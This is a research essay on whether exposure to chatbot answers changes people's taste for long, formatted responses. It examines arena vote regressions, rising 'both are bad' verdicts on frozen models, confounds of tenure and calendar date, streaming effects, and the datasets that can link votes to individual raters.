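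One pattern in the French votes fits a cue of this kind. When people voted after a single question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning, with the other measured features held constant. After a longer conversation, the odds were only 3.1% higher. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting matters less once voters have seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two sets of votes may differ in other ways. A reading heuristic learned at school could also produce this pattern, since it too is most useful to someone with little other information.

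### Tiring of the style, or coming to distrust it

Exposure can also lower liking. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor model in which people first come to like something as they learn it is harmless, then grow bored with it. Boredom may come sooner with simple things because people learn them faster. A chatbot's layout is much simpler than its content, so people might tire of the layout while they still value the content.

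*Changing the Tune* is a closer parallel, because its listeners grew tired of a type of music. They heard music expressing one emotion up to eight times, and liked that type less the more they heard of it. Their liking for music expressing a contrasting emotion showed no such trend, and after eight presentations they clearly preferred the contrasting music. If people react to text in the same way, raters could like a plain paragraph more after a long run of bulleted answers because it is novel. This kind of boredom depends on recent exposure, so it should fade after a break.

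If liking comes first and boredom later, λ must vary with exposure. Suppose exposure adds 0.06E − 0.01E² to a person's taste, with E again in thousands of formatted answers. Taste peaks at 0.09 above its starting level after three thousand answers and returns to that level after six thousand. A researcher who compared never-users with people who had read six thousand would estimate λ as zero and might wrongly conclude that exposure had no effect.

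People may also come to associate the style with careless machine writing. They first have to recognise it, which experience seems to teach them to do. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) lists a flowery, formal tone and neat conclusions that repeat earlier points among the signs of AI-generated text.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) may show recognition turning into dislike. Participants read pairs of similar texts and, 52.4% of the time, chose the one with more of the words that training on human feedback had probably promoted. When that text contained the word "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers suspect that readers noticed the word and disliked it, but they had not planned to examine "nuanced", so other studies would need to replicate the result.

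Dislike of machine writing does not always show up in people's choices. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 researchers in language technology to compare passages from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. On average, the researchers rated the polished versions clearer and more exciting. Yet the five interviewed afterwards were generally negative about such writing. They named bullet lists and punctuation among its giveaways, but often could not tell which passages GPT-3.5 had polished. Miletić and Falk left out pairs with obvious traces of formatting, so the ratings concern wording more than layout.

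In an arena, chatbots write both answers, so distrust would make raters less likely to choose the one that looks more like typical chatbot writing. Unlike boredom, distrust should last through a break, because raters would still remember the poor answers that caused it.

### Predictions, and where they overlap

The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts if it is the only source of a taste for formatting. The satiation predictions assume that people start with some liking for formatting that can wear off. A dagger marks a cell that matches at least one other cell in its column.

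| Explanation | Never-users | Longer use (tenure) | Withdrawal of exposure | Human-written text in the same layout | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation by liking | No taste † | Taste rises † | Taste fades | Same taste † | No gain † |
| Learned cue | No taste † | Taste rises † | No change † | Little or no taste | No gain † |
| Stable heuristic | Taste present † | No change † | No change † | Same taste † | No gain † |
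| Real usefulness | Taste present † | No change † | No change † | Same taste † | Gain from formatting |
| Satiation | Taste present † | Taste falls | Taste recovers | Weaker taste in heavy users | No gain † |

Habituation by liking and a learned cue predict the same results for people who have never used chatbots and for length of use, at least while formatting is correlated with quality. Comparing heavy users with novices could therefore show that exposure matters without showing how. Text by human writers is a better test, because a person who likes the layout should also like it in a garden centre leaflet, while a person who trusts it only as a sign of a good chatbot has no reason to prefer the formatted leaflet. This test cannot separate a cue from a norm that applies only to chatbots, because such a norm would not carry over to the leaflet either.

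Withdrawal could separate liking from trust, but it is hard to choose the length of the break because nobody knows how long a liking for a text layout lasts. If the break is too short, habituation would look like a stable heuristic. A short break might even raise liking, which would look like recovery from satiation. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* notes that researchers consider a delay between two viewings important for the second to increase liking.

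Even people who never use chatbots are probably not a zero-exposure group, since they can absorb chatbot style from other people's writing. Miletić and Falk compared some 20,000 papers on language technology from before ChatGPT with about 17,500 from after it. Many of the general words that became more common, such as "utilize" and "comprehensive", were also words that GPT-3.5 tended to add when it polished older passages. Never-users have also become rare, and those who remain may differ from everyone else in age, work or reading habits, which would show up as a difference in a(i).

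The stable-heuristic and real-usefulness explanations predict different results only in the last column, so researchers need to test what people understand as well as what they choose. Meta-analyses of signalling differ on who benefits from structure. Richter and colleagues found the benefit mainly among beginners, but the larger analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which Zilinskas and colleagues discuss, found no sign that the benefit depended on prior knowledge.

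Better comprehension would not rule out habit, because a rater could understand the formatted answer better and still choose it for its familiar look. Researchers could check whether the people whose comprehension improves most with formatting also choose it most often. If formatting helped only experienced chatbot users, the most likely reason would be practice with the layout, and trials that randomise chatbot use could test that directly.

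## Trends in arena votes over time

If reading chatbot answers makes people fonder of long, formatted ones, the style coefficients in arena votes should have risen as chatbots spread. Arenas date every vote, so researchers can check this by fitting the regression to each month's votes and tracking the coefficients. But a coefficient can rise, fall or stay level for reasons unrelated to raters' tastes.

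### How a coefficient can move while tastes stay the same

A change in the mix of votes can move the coefficient even if no new voters join. Suppose 80% of voters weigh length at 0.1 and 20% weigh it at 0.4. If everyone votes equally often, the pooled coefficient is about 0.16. If the second group starts voting four times as often as the first, it will cast half of the votes, and the coefficient will rise to about 0.25. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a large log of Chatbot Arena votes and found that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes they studied, so a small group can have a large influence on the pooled coefficient.

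The coefficient also depends on how much paired answers differ in length, because it measures the effect of one standard deviation of that difference. Suppose voters' taste is fixed at 0.001 per extra token. If the standard deviation is 200 tokens, the coefficient is 0.2. If chatbots come to differ more and the standard deviation grows to 300 tokens, the coefficient rises to 0.3, even though an answer with 200 extra tokens would still win 55% of otherwise even contests.

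Answers on Chatbot Arena became longer and more heavily formatted between 2024 and 2025. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compares answers from June to August 2024 with answers from April to July 2025. Average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens, and its standard deviation rose from 907 to 1,393. The average number of bold phrases rose from 6 to 18, and its standard deviation rose from 15 to 32. These figures describe single answers, not the gap between two answers to the same prompt. If those gaps widened in proportion to the standard deviations, raters whose taste for each extra token and bold phrase stayed constant would still produce a standardized length coefficient about 54% higher in 2025 and a bold coefficient about twice as high.

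LMSYS measures length differences as a proportion of the two answers' combined length, which helps only if voters also judge length proportionally. If they do, doubling the length of every answer leaves the coefficient unchanged, but if they value each extra token equally, the coefficient doubles because the same proportional gap contains twice as many tokens. Even when voters judge length proportionally, the coefficient rises if the proportional gaps become more varied.

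Diminishing returns work in the other direction. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the French votes by answer length, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. In an otherwise even contest, the longer answer would win 59% of the votes in the first case and just under 52% in the second. Half of the French answers were longer than 691 tokens. In 2020, OpenAI's raters also preferred longer summaries, but their preference levelled off in much the same way at greater lengths.

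If every chatbot started to write long answers, voters would seldom face the comparisons in which length matters most, and the coefficient would fall. On the scale of the regression, the French figures are about 0.37 for short answers and 0.06 for long ones. Their average is 0.21 if short and long answers are equally common, and 0.12 if four fifths of the answers are long. A real pooled coefficient would not follow these averages exactly. The French estimate for all answers together is only 8.3%, close to the figure for long answers, probably because most large gaps in length occur between long answers, and large gaps have the most influence on the fitted slope.

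A flat length coefficient therefore doesn't prove that voters' taste for length stayed constant. If longer answers lowered the coefficient by 0.05 while voters' growing fondness for length raised it by 0.05, the published figure would not change.

### The published coefficients

LMSYS's August 2024 regression produced coefficients of about 0.25 for length and 0.031 for lists. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) reported new coefficients for the same arena of 0.2381 for length, 0.0290 for headers, 0.0201 for lists and 0.0135 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would have won 56.2% of the votes by the 2024 estimate and 55.9% by the 2025 one. One standard deviation more bold text would have added only about a third of a percentage point by the 2025 estimate.

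The two sets of coefficients come from different regressions, but at face value they count against habituation. Length and lists had slightly less influence on votes after people had eight more months to get used to chatbots, whose answers were growing longer and more heavily formatted.

The 2025 regression also included the number of emoji and the tone of each answer, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. Voters favored a very positive tone, with a coefficient of 0.0285, over a neutral one, with a coefficient of −0.0258. Tone overlaps with length and formatting, since the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.0419 when those were left out. The 2024 regression had no term for tone, so it could have attributed to length or lists some of the effect that the 2025 regression attributed to tone. Adding length had already cut LMSYS's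 coefficient for lists by more than two thirds, so a change of method could easily produce a further fall to 0.0201. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also gives no confidence intervals for its coefficients, so readers cannot tell whether a change of 0.01 is more than chance.

The way analysts count undecided votes can also make a stable preference for length look like a growing one. In Caoui's English-language data, voters picked a winner in 62.5% of comparisons in 2024 and 72.5% in 2025. The rest were ties or votes that both answers were bad. Some analysts count such a vote as half a win for each answer, which pulls every coefficient towards zero. Suppose an answer with a given advantage in length wins 56% of the decisive votes in both years. With the undecided votes counted as half wins, its score is 53.8% in 2024 and 54.4% in 2025, and the coefficient rises from 0.15 to 0.17 although voters'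 preference for length has not changed.

The two regressions may even share votes. If the 2025 regression used every vote the arena had collected by then, it would include the votes from 2024, and any recent change in taste would look smaller than it was.

Later estimates come from other sites. Huang and colleagues' 0.17 for length comes from their contest between agent-trained assistants, and the French estimates use a different scale. The drop from 0.25 and 0.24 to 0.17 would mostly reflect the change of website, so these figures don't establish a steady decline in the taste for length. A usable series would need the same arena, features and treatment of ties in separate periods. It would also need a fixed unit, such as the effect of doubling an answer's length, because a standard deviation changes with the answers.

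### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The most thorough study of how arena voters have changed is about their standards, not their taste for style. Chen and colleagues start from a common complaint that chatbots like ChatGPT have become worse. In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot has changed or the people judging it have. It is easier on Chatbot Arena, where many models stayed the same while voters judged them for months without knowing their names.

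The researchers used a public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only "frozen" models, which were either dated versions that a company had promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, or models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) developers had published. They dropped 23 names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models. Their main outcome was the share of "both are bad" votes:

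P(both are bad) = α_pair + β · months

Here α_pair is a separate constant for each pair of models. It absorbs everything about the two models that stays the same over time, including how often their answers fall short. The monthly change β therefore depends only on how votes on the same pair change over time.

Voters became harsher. The share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month across the whole period, from a base that averaged 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The table gives the monthly rise in several subsets of the votes.

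| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all votes | 1.71 |
| Same pair, 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same pair, easy English prompts, one question only | 1.30 |
| Same pair, models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by the voter's month of arrival | 1.25 |

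A change in who votes cannot fully explain the rise. The log contains a scrambled identifier for each voter, and 24,508 of these appear over at least a month. They make up only 6% of identifiers but account for 29% of votes. When the researchers compared earlier and later votes under the same identifier, the rise was at least as steep as in the full set.

Newcomers' votes changed as well. On the same pair, a person's first recorded vote was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. These people had no earlier votes in the log, so they probably acquired their higher standards elsewhere, perhaps from better chatbots they already used.

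The ranking of the models hardly moved. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That share had fallen in the early months of the log, when there were few votes. Voters who had just seen an especially good model were no harsher in their next comparison. The upward drift was significant for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes. It averaged 1.40 points a month, but this fell to 0.19 once the researchers subtracted the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs.

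The weakest point in this evidence is that the prompts may have changed. The same person may ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do, and even a frozen model would then fail more often. The log has labels for language, code, mathematics and seven kinds of difficulty, and adjusting for these and conversation length only reduced the monthly rise from 1.71 to 1.57 points. But the log does not include the prompts themselves, so Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to influence votes to explain the whole trend. Their influence would have to be 36 times as strong as that of the recorded features under a common assumption about how much of the voting could be explained by prompts, and 2.7 times as strong under a looser assumption. Among prompts that recur often, the estimate was similar to the main one but too imprecise to rule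 out zero.

LMSYS derived the voter identifiers from network addresses, so one identifier can cover a whole office and one person can have several. A voter who rejects more answers may have adopted a higher standard, or may be reading more closely and finding more mistakes.

The study has little direct evidence about raters' taste in style. It uses answer length only as a control and to check whether companies had changed how they ran a frozen model, and the log has no answer text in which to count headings or bold phrases. Raters' standards can also rise without their taste changing. Someone can reject both answers more often than last year but still give headings the same weight when they do pick one. A person's fondness for headings could also double without changing what they find acceptable.

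The stable ranking doesn't show whether raters' preference for length grew, either. A growing preference would have raised the stronger model's share of wins in pairs where it wrote the longer answer and lowered it in pairs where it wrote the shorter one, and the two effects could cancel out.

The study does make a change in taste more plausible, because it shows that the same people's judgments can shift considerably within 15 months. It also shows that a site-wide average can hide such a shift. The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole arena barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the models improved as voters became harsher. In Caoui's English-language data, the share then fell from 18.8% in the summer of 2024 to 11.4% in 2025. Either voters' standards had stopped rising as fast, or the models had begun to improve faster than those standards rose.

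### Why experience and date are hard to separate

Suppose researchers did find that voters give length more weight each month. They would want to know whether this comes from experience with chatbots (tenure), from differences between early and late adopters (start date), or from something that affected everybody at once (calendar date). A simple model adds the three:

taste = u · tenure + s · start date + d · calendar date

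Start date, tenure and calendar date are not independent, because the calendar date is the start date plus the tenure. Someone who started in January 2024 and votes in July 2024, for example, has a tenure of six months. Adding any number to both u and s and subtracting it from d therefore gives the same prediction for every voter on every date, so no number of votes is enough to tell which values are right.

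The rise in harsher verdicts was about 1.90 points a month for the same voter and 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. One explanation is that something in the world made everyone harsher by 1.25 points a month and experience on the site added another 0.65. Another is that the calendar had no effect, experience added 1.90 points a month, and each month's newcomers started 1.25 points harsher than the last. Both explanations fit the two figures exactly. In terms of the taste equation, the first puts most of the change in p(t), and the second puts it in the exposure effect and the voters' starting tastes.

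The data do determine the difference between u and s, which is 0.65 in this example, so voters with longer tenure should be harsher on any given day. In the same calendar month, people with at least ten earlier votes were indeed 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer. But this could still be because those who joined early, or who stayed, were harsher by nature. Comparisons of the same voter over time also depend on people who keep coming back, and selective drop-out can make those people unrepresentative.

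Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring exposure itself. Of two people who started a year ago, one may have read 200 answers and the other 5,000, so the calendar doesn't determine exposure. Chen and colleagues partly did this by accounting for how many votes each identifier had already cast, which reduced the monthly rise from 1.90 to 1.50 points. But votes on one website are a poor measure of reading, since most people use chatbots mainly elsewhere. They also found that the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly with time (correlation 0.99), so they could not distinguish the effect of better chatbots from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

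Sudden events are more useful than slow trends for telling habituation apart from stable reading heuristics. Suppose a major chatbot switched from bullets to plain prose one week, and its users' votes changed soon afterwards while other people's did not. Start date and tenure would be unlikely to explain the change, because both change smoothly.

### Different questions and different delivery

The questions people bring to an arena also change, and the value of formatting depends on the question. Caoui used about 85,000 votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate voters' preferences for each prompt from a numerical summary of its meaning. Longer answers did better on every kind of task. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted facts or practical guidance, and somewhat less in mathematics. In writing tasks, tables helped little and sometimes hurt. The French votes show a similar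 pattern for bold text. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for requests for advice and 15.1% higher odds for writing. For translation, the association was negative but too uncertain to interpret. They sorted the prompts by keyword and did not check the accuracy, so these figures are rough.

The mix of tasks on Chatbot Arena shifted towards those that suit formatting. In Caoui's English-language data, requests for facts and practical guidance together rose from 43% of comparisons in 2024 to 60% in 2025, while writing fell from 23% to 14% and mathematics from 11% to 4%. If the coefficient for tables had been 0.3 for facts and guidance and zero for everything else in both years, the pooled coefficient would have risen from 0.13 to 0.18 without any change in raters' preferences within each type of task.

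Conversations on Chatbot Arena also became shorter, from an average of 1.37 questions to 1.26. If bold text affects votes there most when raters ask only one question, as it did in the French arena, this would have slightly raised Chatbot Arena's formatting coefficients.

Caoui's estimates also show that a change of voters could matter, because people disagree far more about style than about ability. For an average prompt, the mean taste for length was 0.69, with a standard deviation across people of 1.10. For bold text, the mean was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.68. If tastes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 74% of voters like extra length and 26% dislike it, while 56% like bold text and 44% dislike it. Replacing the voters with a group whose average taste for bold was a tenth of a standard deviation higher would raise the mean from 0.10 to 0.17.

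An average can hide these disagreements. When Caoui assumed that all voters had the same taste for length, he estimated it at 0.09. The estimate rose to 0.49 when he let tastes differ between people, and to 0.69 when he also let them differ between prompts. Simple regressions like those behind the arena rankings may therefore give a poor estimate of even the average taste at one moment. But these figures come from a preliminary draft. Caoui also combined the votes from both years, so the figures describe how tastes vary between people and tasks but not how they changed.

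The website can also change. Chen and colleagues found 56 revisions to the code of Chatbot Arena's voting page between May 2023 and August 2024, eleven of them substantial. The share of "both are bad" votes changed by an average of 1.6 points in either direction around those eleven, but it changed by just as much around comparison dates. The revisions therefore probably don't explain the harsher verdicts, but they could still have affected how much style influenced votes. For example, wider columns would reduce the scrolling needed to read a long answer, so voters might mind its length less.

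An experiment in the French arena shows how large such an effect can be. Chatbots normally stream their answers, so the text appears on the screen as the model writes it. From March 2026, when someone entered an opening prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either streamed a new answer or displayed the stored one in a fraction of a second. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 texts that the site had presented both ways. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once.

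That is a gap of 28 points between identical texts, several times the roughly six points that LMSYS estimates for a standard deviation of length. Voters also described the stored version as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. The random draw makes this much stronger evidence than a vote regression, although it covers only prompts that people entered more than once. Voters may have felt that less work had gone into an instant answer, or found text easier to follow when it appeared at a readable pace.

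If a site began to store answers halfway through a series of votes, that change alone could shift its style coefficients. Streaming might also add to the appeal of length, since a long answer takes longer to appear and may look like more work. Extra waiting by itself doesn't seem to help. In *Worth the Wait?*, answers that streamed more slowly than usual for their length did not win noticeably more often, and the results rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points for a doubling of the wait. But that comparison holds length fixed, so it cannot show whether seeing more text arrive impresses people. Researchers could test this by showing long and short answers both streamed and all at once, then checking whether length matters less without streaming.

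### A better test with existing logs

The log behind the study of harsher verdicts could also support a proper test of whether voters' taste for length changed, because it records how many tokens each answer contained. A researcher could keep the frozen pairs and the decisive votes and fit

P(A wins) = σ(α_pair + (γ_voter + δ · months) · ln(length_A / length_B))

As before, α_pair captures the lasting difference between the two models. γ_voter is the weight a voter gave length at the start of the log, and δ is the monthly change in that weight. Because length enters as a logarithm, doubling it has the same effect for a given weight, whatever the typical length of an answer that month. With a weight of 0.3, an answer twice as long as an otherwise equal rival would win about 55% of the votes.

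Answer length has to be measured in each comparison rather than inferred from the model's name, because it was not constant even for frozen models. Of the 40 that Chen and colleagues checked, only 8 met their test for stability. It would also be sensible to use only single-question conversations, which supply 86% of the votes. Estimating δ separately for short and long answers would keep diminishing returns to length from being mistaken for a change in taste. The log's labels for prompt difficulty and subject would help hold the mix of tasks constant.

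Researchers could then estimate the weight on length in three ways: with one weight shared by all voters, with a separate weight for each voter, and with first recorded votes only. If the shared weight rose but the weights of individual voters did not, the mix of voters had probably changed. If the weight rose within voters but not in first votes, experience on the site would be a plausible cause. If it rose in both, something outside the arena was also changing people's preferences, possibly the chatbot answers they read elsewhere. If it rose in none of the three analyses, it would be hard to defend a claim of strong habituation to length during those 15 months.

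Such a test could detect a fairly large effect but might miss a modest one. Voters whose logged votes span at least a month cast about 365,000 votes on frozen pairs, around 15 each, and perhaps 230,000 of these picked a winner. If each person's votes are typically spread over several weeks, the standard error of δ would be roughly 0.003 a month for each standard deviation of length. Someone who reads 1,800 answers a year and whose taste for length rises by 0.05 per thousand answers would change by 0.0075 a month, about two and a half standard errors. But votes from the same week or on the same models tend to be correlated, and allowing for this more than doubled the standard error in the main analysis of harsher verdicts. A similar increase here would make the change indistinguishable from chance.

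Formatting is harder to study because the log of token counts has no text. Li and colleagues released the votes from their 2024 analysis with counts of headers, lists and bold phrases. The same regression would work for formatting if those records can be matched to voter identifiers. The full conversations that Caoui used identify users in 2024, but they cover only three months, with about two votes per person. For 2025 they identify only single sessions, and the French release has no user identifiers. The votes best suited to following individuals therefore end in August 2024, before most of the growth in bold text and headings that Caoui measured.

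## Comparing heavy users with novices

Few published vote datasets follow the same people for years, but researchers can also look for habituation by comparing different people on a single day. If reading chatbot answers teaches people to like long, formatted ones, daily chatbot users should favour them more than people who hardly use chatbots. The comparison requires only a set of votes and one survey question about chatbot use.

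Its main flaw is self-selection: people decide for themselves how much to use chatbots. Someone who likes headings and long lists gets more out of a chatbot that writes them, and so has more reason to come back. Heavy users could then like the style more than novices do even if thousands of answers had changed nobody's taste. In the terms of the taste equation,

heavy users' taste − novices' taste = λ · (E_heavy − E_novice) + (a_heavy − a_novice)

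Here E is a group's average exposure and a is its average fixed taste. We can calculate the left side from votes and roughly estimate the gap in exposure from a survey, but neither source gives us the gap in fixed taste.

Even a weak correlation between taste and use could produce a large gap between heavy users and novices, because people's tastes differ so much. Caoui estimated the average taste for length on Chatbot Arena at 0.69, with a standard deviation across people of 1.10. If taste and chatbot use had a correlation of only 0.3 and exposure had no effect, people whose use is one standard deviation above average would still have an average taste of about 1.02, nearly 50% above the overall average.

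Self-selection can also hide a real effect. Programmers, for example, may use chatbots all day and prefer terse answers. This would lower heavy users' average preference for long, heavily formatted answers, and could offset any increase that came from using chatbots.

### Habit or a fixed difference

Economists faced the same problem in studying employment. A person who had a job last year is more likely than others to have one this year. This may be because working makes people more employable, or because some people were more employable all along. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) used the term "true state dependence" for an effect of past experience itself, and warned that fixed differences between people can be mistaken for it.

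He explained the distinction with urns of coloured balls. Suppose each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back. If some urns hold mostly red balls and others mostly black, people who have drawn red before will tend to draw red again, although no draw affects the next. Now suppose all the urns start the same, but each red draw adds another red ball. Past reds again predict future reds, but now because each red draw makes another more likely. For a chatbot user, drawing red corresponds to choosing the bulleted answer, and a tally of who chose bullets and how often fits either account.

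In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) separated the effects of past experience from those of present conditions by studying Americans who had moved between states. The leading brand of a packaged food often differs from state to state. People who move encounter new shelves, prices and advertisements at once, but they have bought the old brand for years. If only present conditions mattered, they would immediately shop like their new neighbours. About 60% of the gap in purchases between the old state and the new one closed straight after a move, and the rest took more than 20 years to halve. A fixed difference between movers and their neighbours would not shrink with the years since the move, so the slow change suggests an effect of past experience.

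Staff go through a similar move when their company replaces their chatbot with one that writes plain prose, since they did not choose the new style. But habits formed over decades of grocery shopping may fade much more slowly than a taste for bullet points, so the 20-year figure should not be applied to chatbots.

### When the people who dislike the style leave

Selection continues after people join. Suppose 200 people join an arena, 100 with a taste for length of 0.1 and 100 with a taste of 0.4, so the average is 0.25. If half of those with the weaker taste then leave, the average among the remaining 150 rises to (50 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4) / 150, or 0.30, even though nobody's taste has changed.

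If half of the remaining people with the weaker taste also leave in the next period, the average reaches 0.34. A researcher who plotted taste against length of membership would see 0.25, 0.30 and 0.34, a smooth rise that looks like habituation. Comparing newcomers with long-standing members on one day gives the same false result.

The voters' early records can show whether drop-out explains the whole rise. If it does, the people who stayed already averaged 0.30 when they cast their first votes, and the people who left averaged 0.1. If the people who stayed started at 0.25 and ended at 0.30, their own taste changed.

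Paid studies lose people too. Of the 1,500 people who rated answers for the PRISM dataset in 2023, 530 came back for Kirk and colleagues' experiment in 2025. People aged 55 or over made up 20% of the original raters and 26% of those who returned, while the share aged 18 to 24 fell from 20% to 15%. If taste varies with age, this change would shift the average between the two studies.

### From a raw gap to a panel

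An unadjusted comparison of heavy users with novices is the weakest design, because it mixes the effect of exposure with every other difference between the groups. It is still worth making, because a gap near zero would be evidence against a large exposure effect, unless selection worked in the opposite direction or most of the change in taste comes within the first days of use.

A better comparison would match heavy users and novices on task, age and expertise. Researchers would need the text of the prompts and a questionnaire linked to the votes. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), frequent ChatGPT users wrote prompts with a median length of about 45 characters, in under 10 seconds. People with extensive search-engine experience wrote longer prompts, took almost 14 seconds to write them, and spent about 10 seconds longer reading each reply. Short prompts may draw different answers from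 long ones, and hurried readers may rely more on layout, so the two groups could vote differently even if their tastes are the same.

Age can also affect which style people prefer. In *I am here for you* (2025), 66.8% of adolescents preferred a chatbot with a relational, companion-like style, compared with 53.4% of parents. If the heavy users in a study are mostly young, a difference between generations can be mistaken for an effect of use.

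However, adjusting for differences between heavy users and novices can remove part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Comparing only people who write equally short prompts would do this if chatbot use itself taught people to write short prompts. Researchers also cannot adjust for a liking for chatbot style that no questionnaire records.

Comparing a person's first votes with their later ones controls for any liking they already had for long, heavily formatted answers, provided that liking stays constant. Researchers need a lasting identifier for each person and people who keep voting. The study of rising standards on Chatbot Arena used this comparison for harsh verdicts, but nobody appears to have published one for length or formatting. If some people stop voting, a change in taste among those who stay is still real, but it may not be typical, because those who left might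 have grown tired of the style.

Other things change between a person's first vote and their fiftieth, including the models, the person's questions and general fashions. As before, subtracting the change among people whose exposure hardly grew removes influences that affected both groups equally. A first vote is also a poor guide to when someone first used a chatbot. Four fifths of the people in Kirk and colleagues' experiment had already used a language model by November 2023. If most of the change in taste comes early, an arena would record people's votes only after that change had happened.

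The strongest design without random assignment is a panel that measures people's preferences before they use chatbots regularly and again afterwards. It needs raters who are still new to chatbots, repeated measurements with similar answers, and a comparison group whose use stays about the same. But people choose when to start using chatbots, and other changes may happen at the same time. For example, someone who moves to an office job may begin to use a chatbot and to read bulleted reports in the same month, and the estimated effect of the chatbot would then include the effect of the reports.

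Such a panel is now hard to recruit, because so few people have never used a chatbot.

### Which votes can be tied to a person

The PRISM data come closest to that panel. The original survey asked people how familiar they were with language models, whether they had used one and how often. The dataset links these answers to each person's ratings. Kirk and colleagues asked the same questions two years later, when 76% of the participants had increased their use and 4% had reduced it. No other dataset described here combines identifiable raters, repeated ratings and a question about use.

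Its weakness is that the answers are short. Those from 2023 had a 50-word limit, and in 2025 the average opening answer from each type of model was only 262 to 355 characters long, or roughly 45 to 60 words. Researchers could compare the weight raters gave to length at the two dates, separately for people who had never used a chatbot as of 2023 and people who already used one often. This would show whether raters had come to prefer 60 words to 40, which is very different from preferring 900 tokens to 500. For the first group, the comparison would also rest on about 400 opening choices in 2025, made by 103 participants.

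Early releases from Chatbot Arena include voter identifiers but don't record how much voters use chatbots elsewhere. One of them, a set of conversations from 2023, has identifiers for 13,383 users. The larger vote log, which runs to August 2024, also has identifiers but no answer text.

Two studies from 2026 describe the French arena's data differently because the arena has published it in two forms. Zilinskas and colleagues used a consolidated release from July 2026, which has one row for each turn of a conversation and no user identifier, so they could not tell whether two votes came from the same person. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues used an earlier release, which has separate datasets for conversations, votes and reactions. That release includes an anonymised visitor identifier and covers 410,016 conversations and 149,209 votes from October 2024 to 18 May 2026.

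Researchers can use the earlier French release to follow individuals well beyond August 2024, when the Chatbot Arena log stops. It includes the text of the answers and the reasons visitors ticked from a list that included clear formatting. They could test whether returning visitors give bold text more weight in their later votes and tick clear formatting more often.

The identifiers don't correspond exactly to individual people. Visitors without a stored cookie (a small file that lets a site recognise a browser) all share one identifier, which covers 50,628 conversations. Chen and colleagues left it out whenever they compared a visitor with themselves. They also removed 119 identifiers that had each started more than 20 conversations in a single day, because these looked automated. The site doesn't require an account, and many schools and universities use it, so a whole class sharing a computer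 may count as one visitor, while a student with a phone and a laptop may count as two.

Repeat votes from the same visitor may also be scarce. The 1,005 decisive votes in Chen and colleagues' main test of delivery came from 862 visitors. That test covered only prompts that people had entered more than once, so visitors may each have more votes in the full release.

WildChat, by contrast, has data on users' exposure to chatbot answers but not on their preferences. It offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and its largest release covers April 2023 to July 2025. Researchers can use the hashed IP addresses to estimate how many answers a user had read on the site, and in what style. But users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings.

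| Data | Can researchers recognise a returning person? | Question about chatbot use? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, with its 2025 follow-up | Yes | Yes, in both years | Very short answers |
| Chatbot Arena conversations, 2023 | Yes | No | Few votes per person |
| Chatbot Arena vote log, to August 2024 | Roughly, by network address | No | No answer text |
| French arena, release to May 2026 | Roughly, by browser | No | Shared computers and missing cookies |
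| French arena, July 2026 release | No | No | Votes cannot be linked to each other |
| WildChat | Roughly, by network address | No | No ratings |

### How much one voter's record can show

An identifier is of little use if the user voted only a few times. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) selected users with at least 25 votes from the 2023 Chatbot Arena conversations. Only 115 of the 13,383 users (under 1%) qualified. They had entered 59 different prompts on average, and the most active had entered 380.

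Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of the 115 people, using only that person's votes, and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes. With Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts both competitors' scores after each contest, the average correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43. With the Bradley–Terry model, it was 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individuals prefer.

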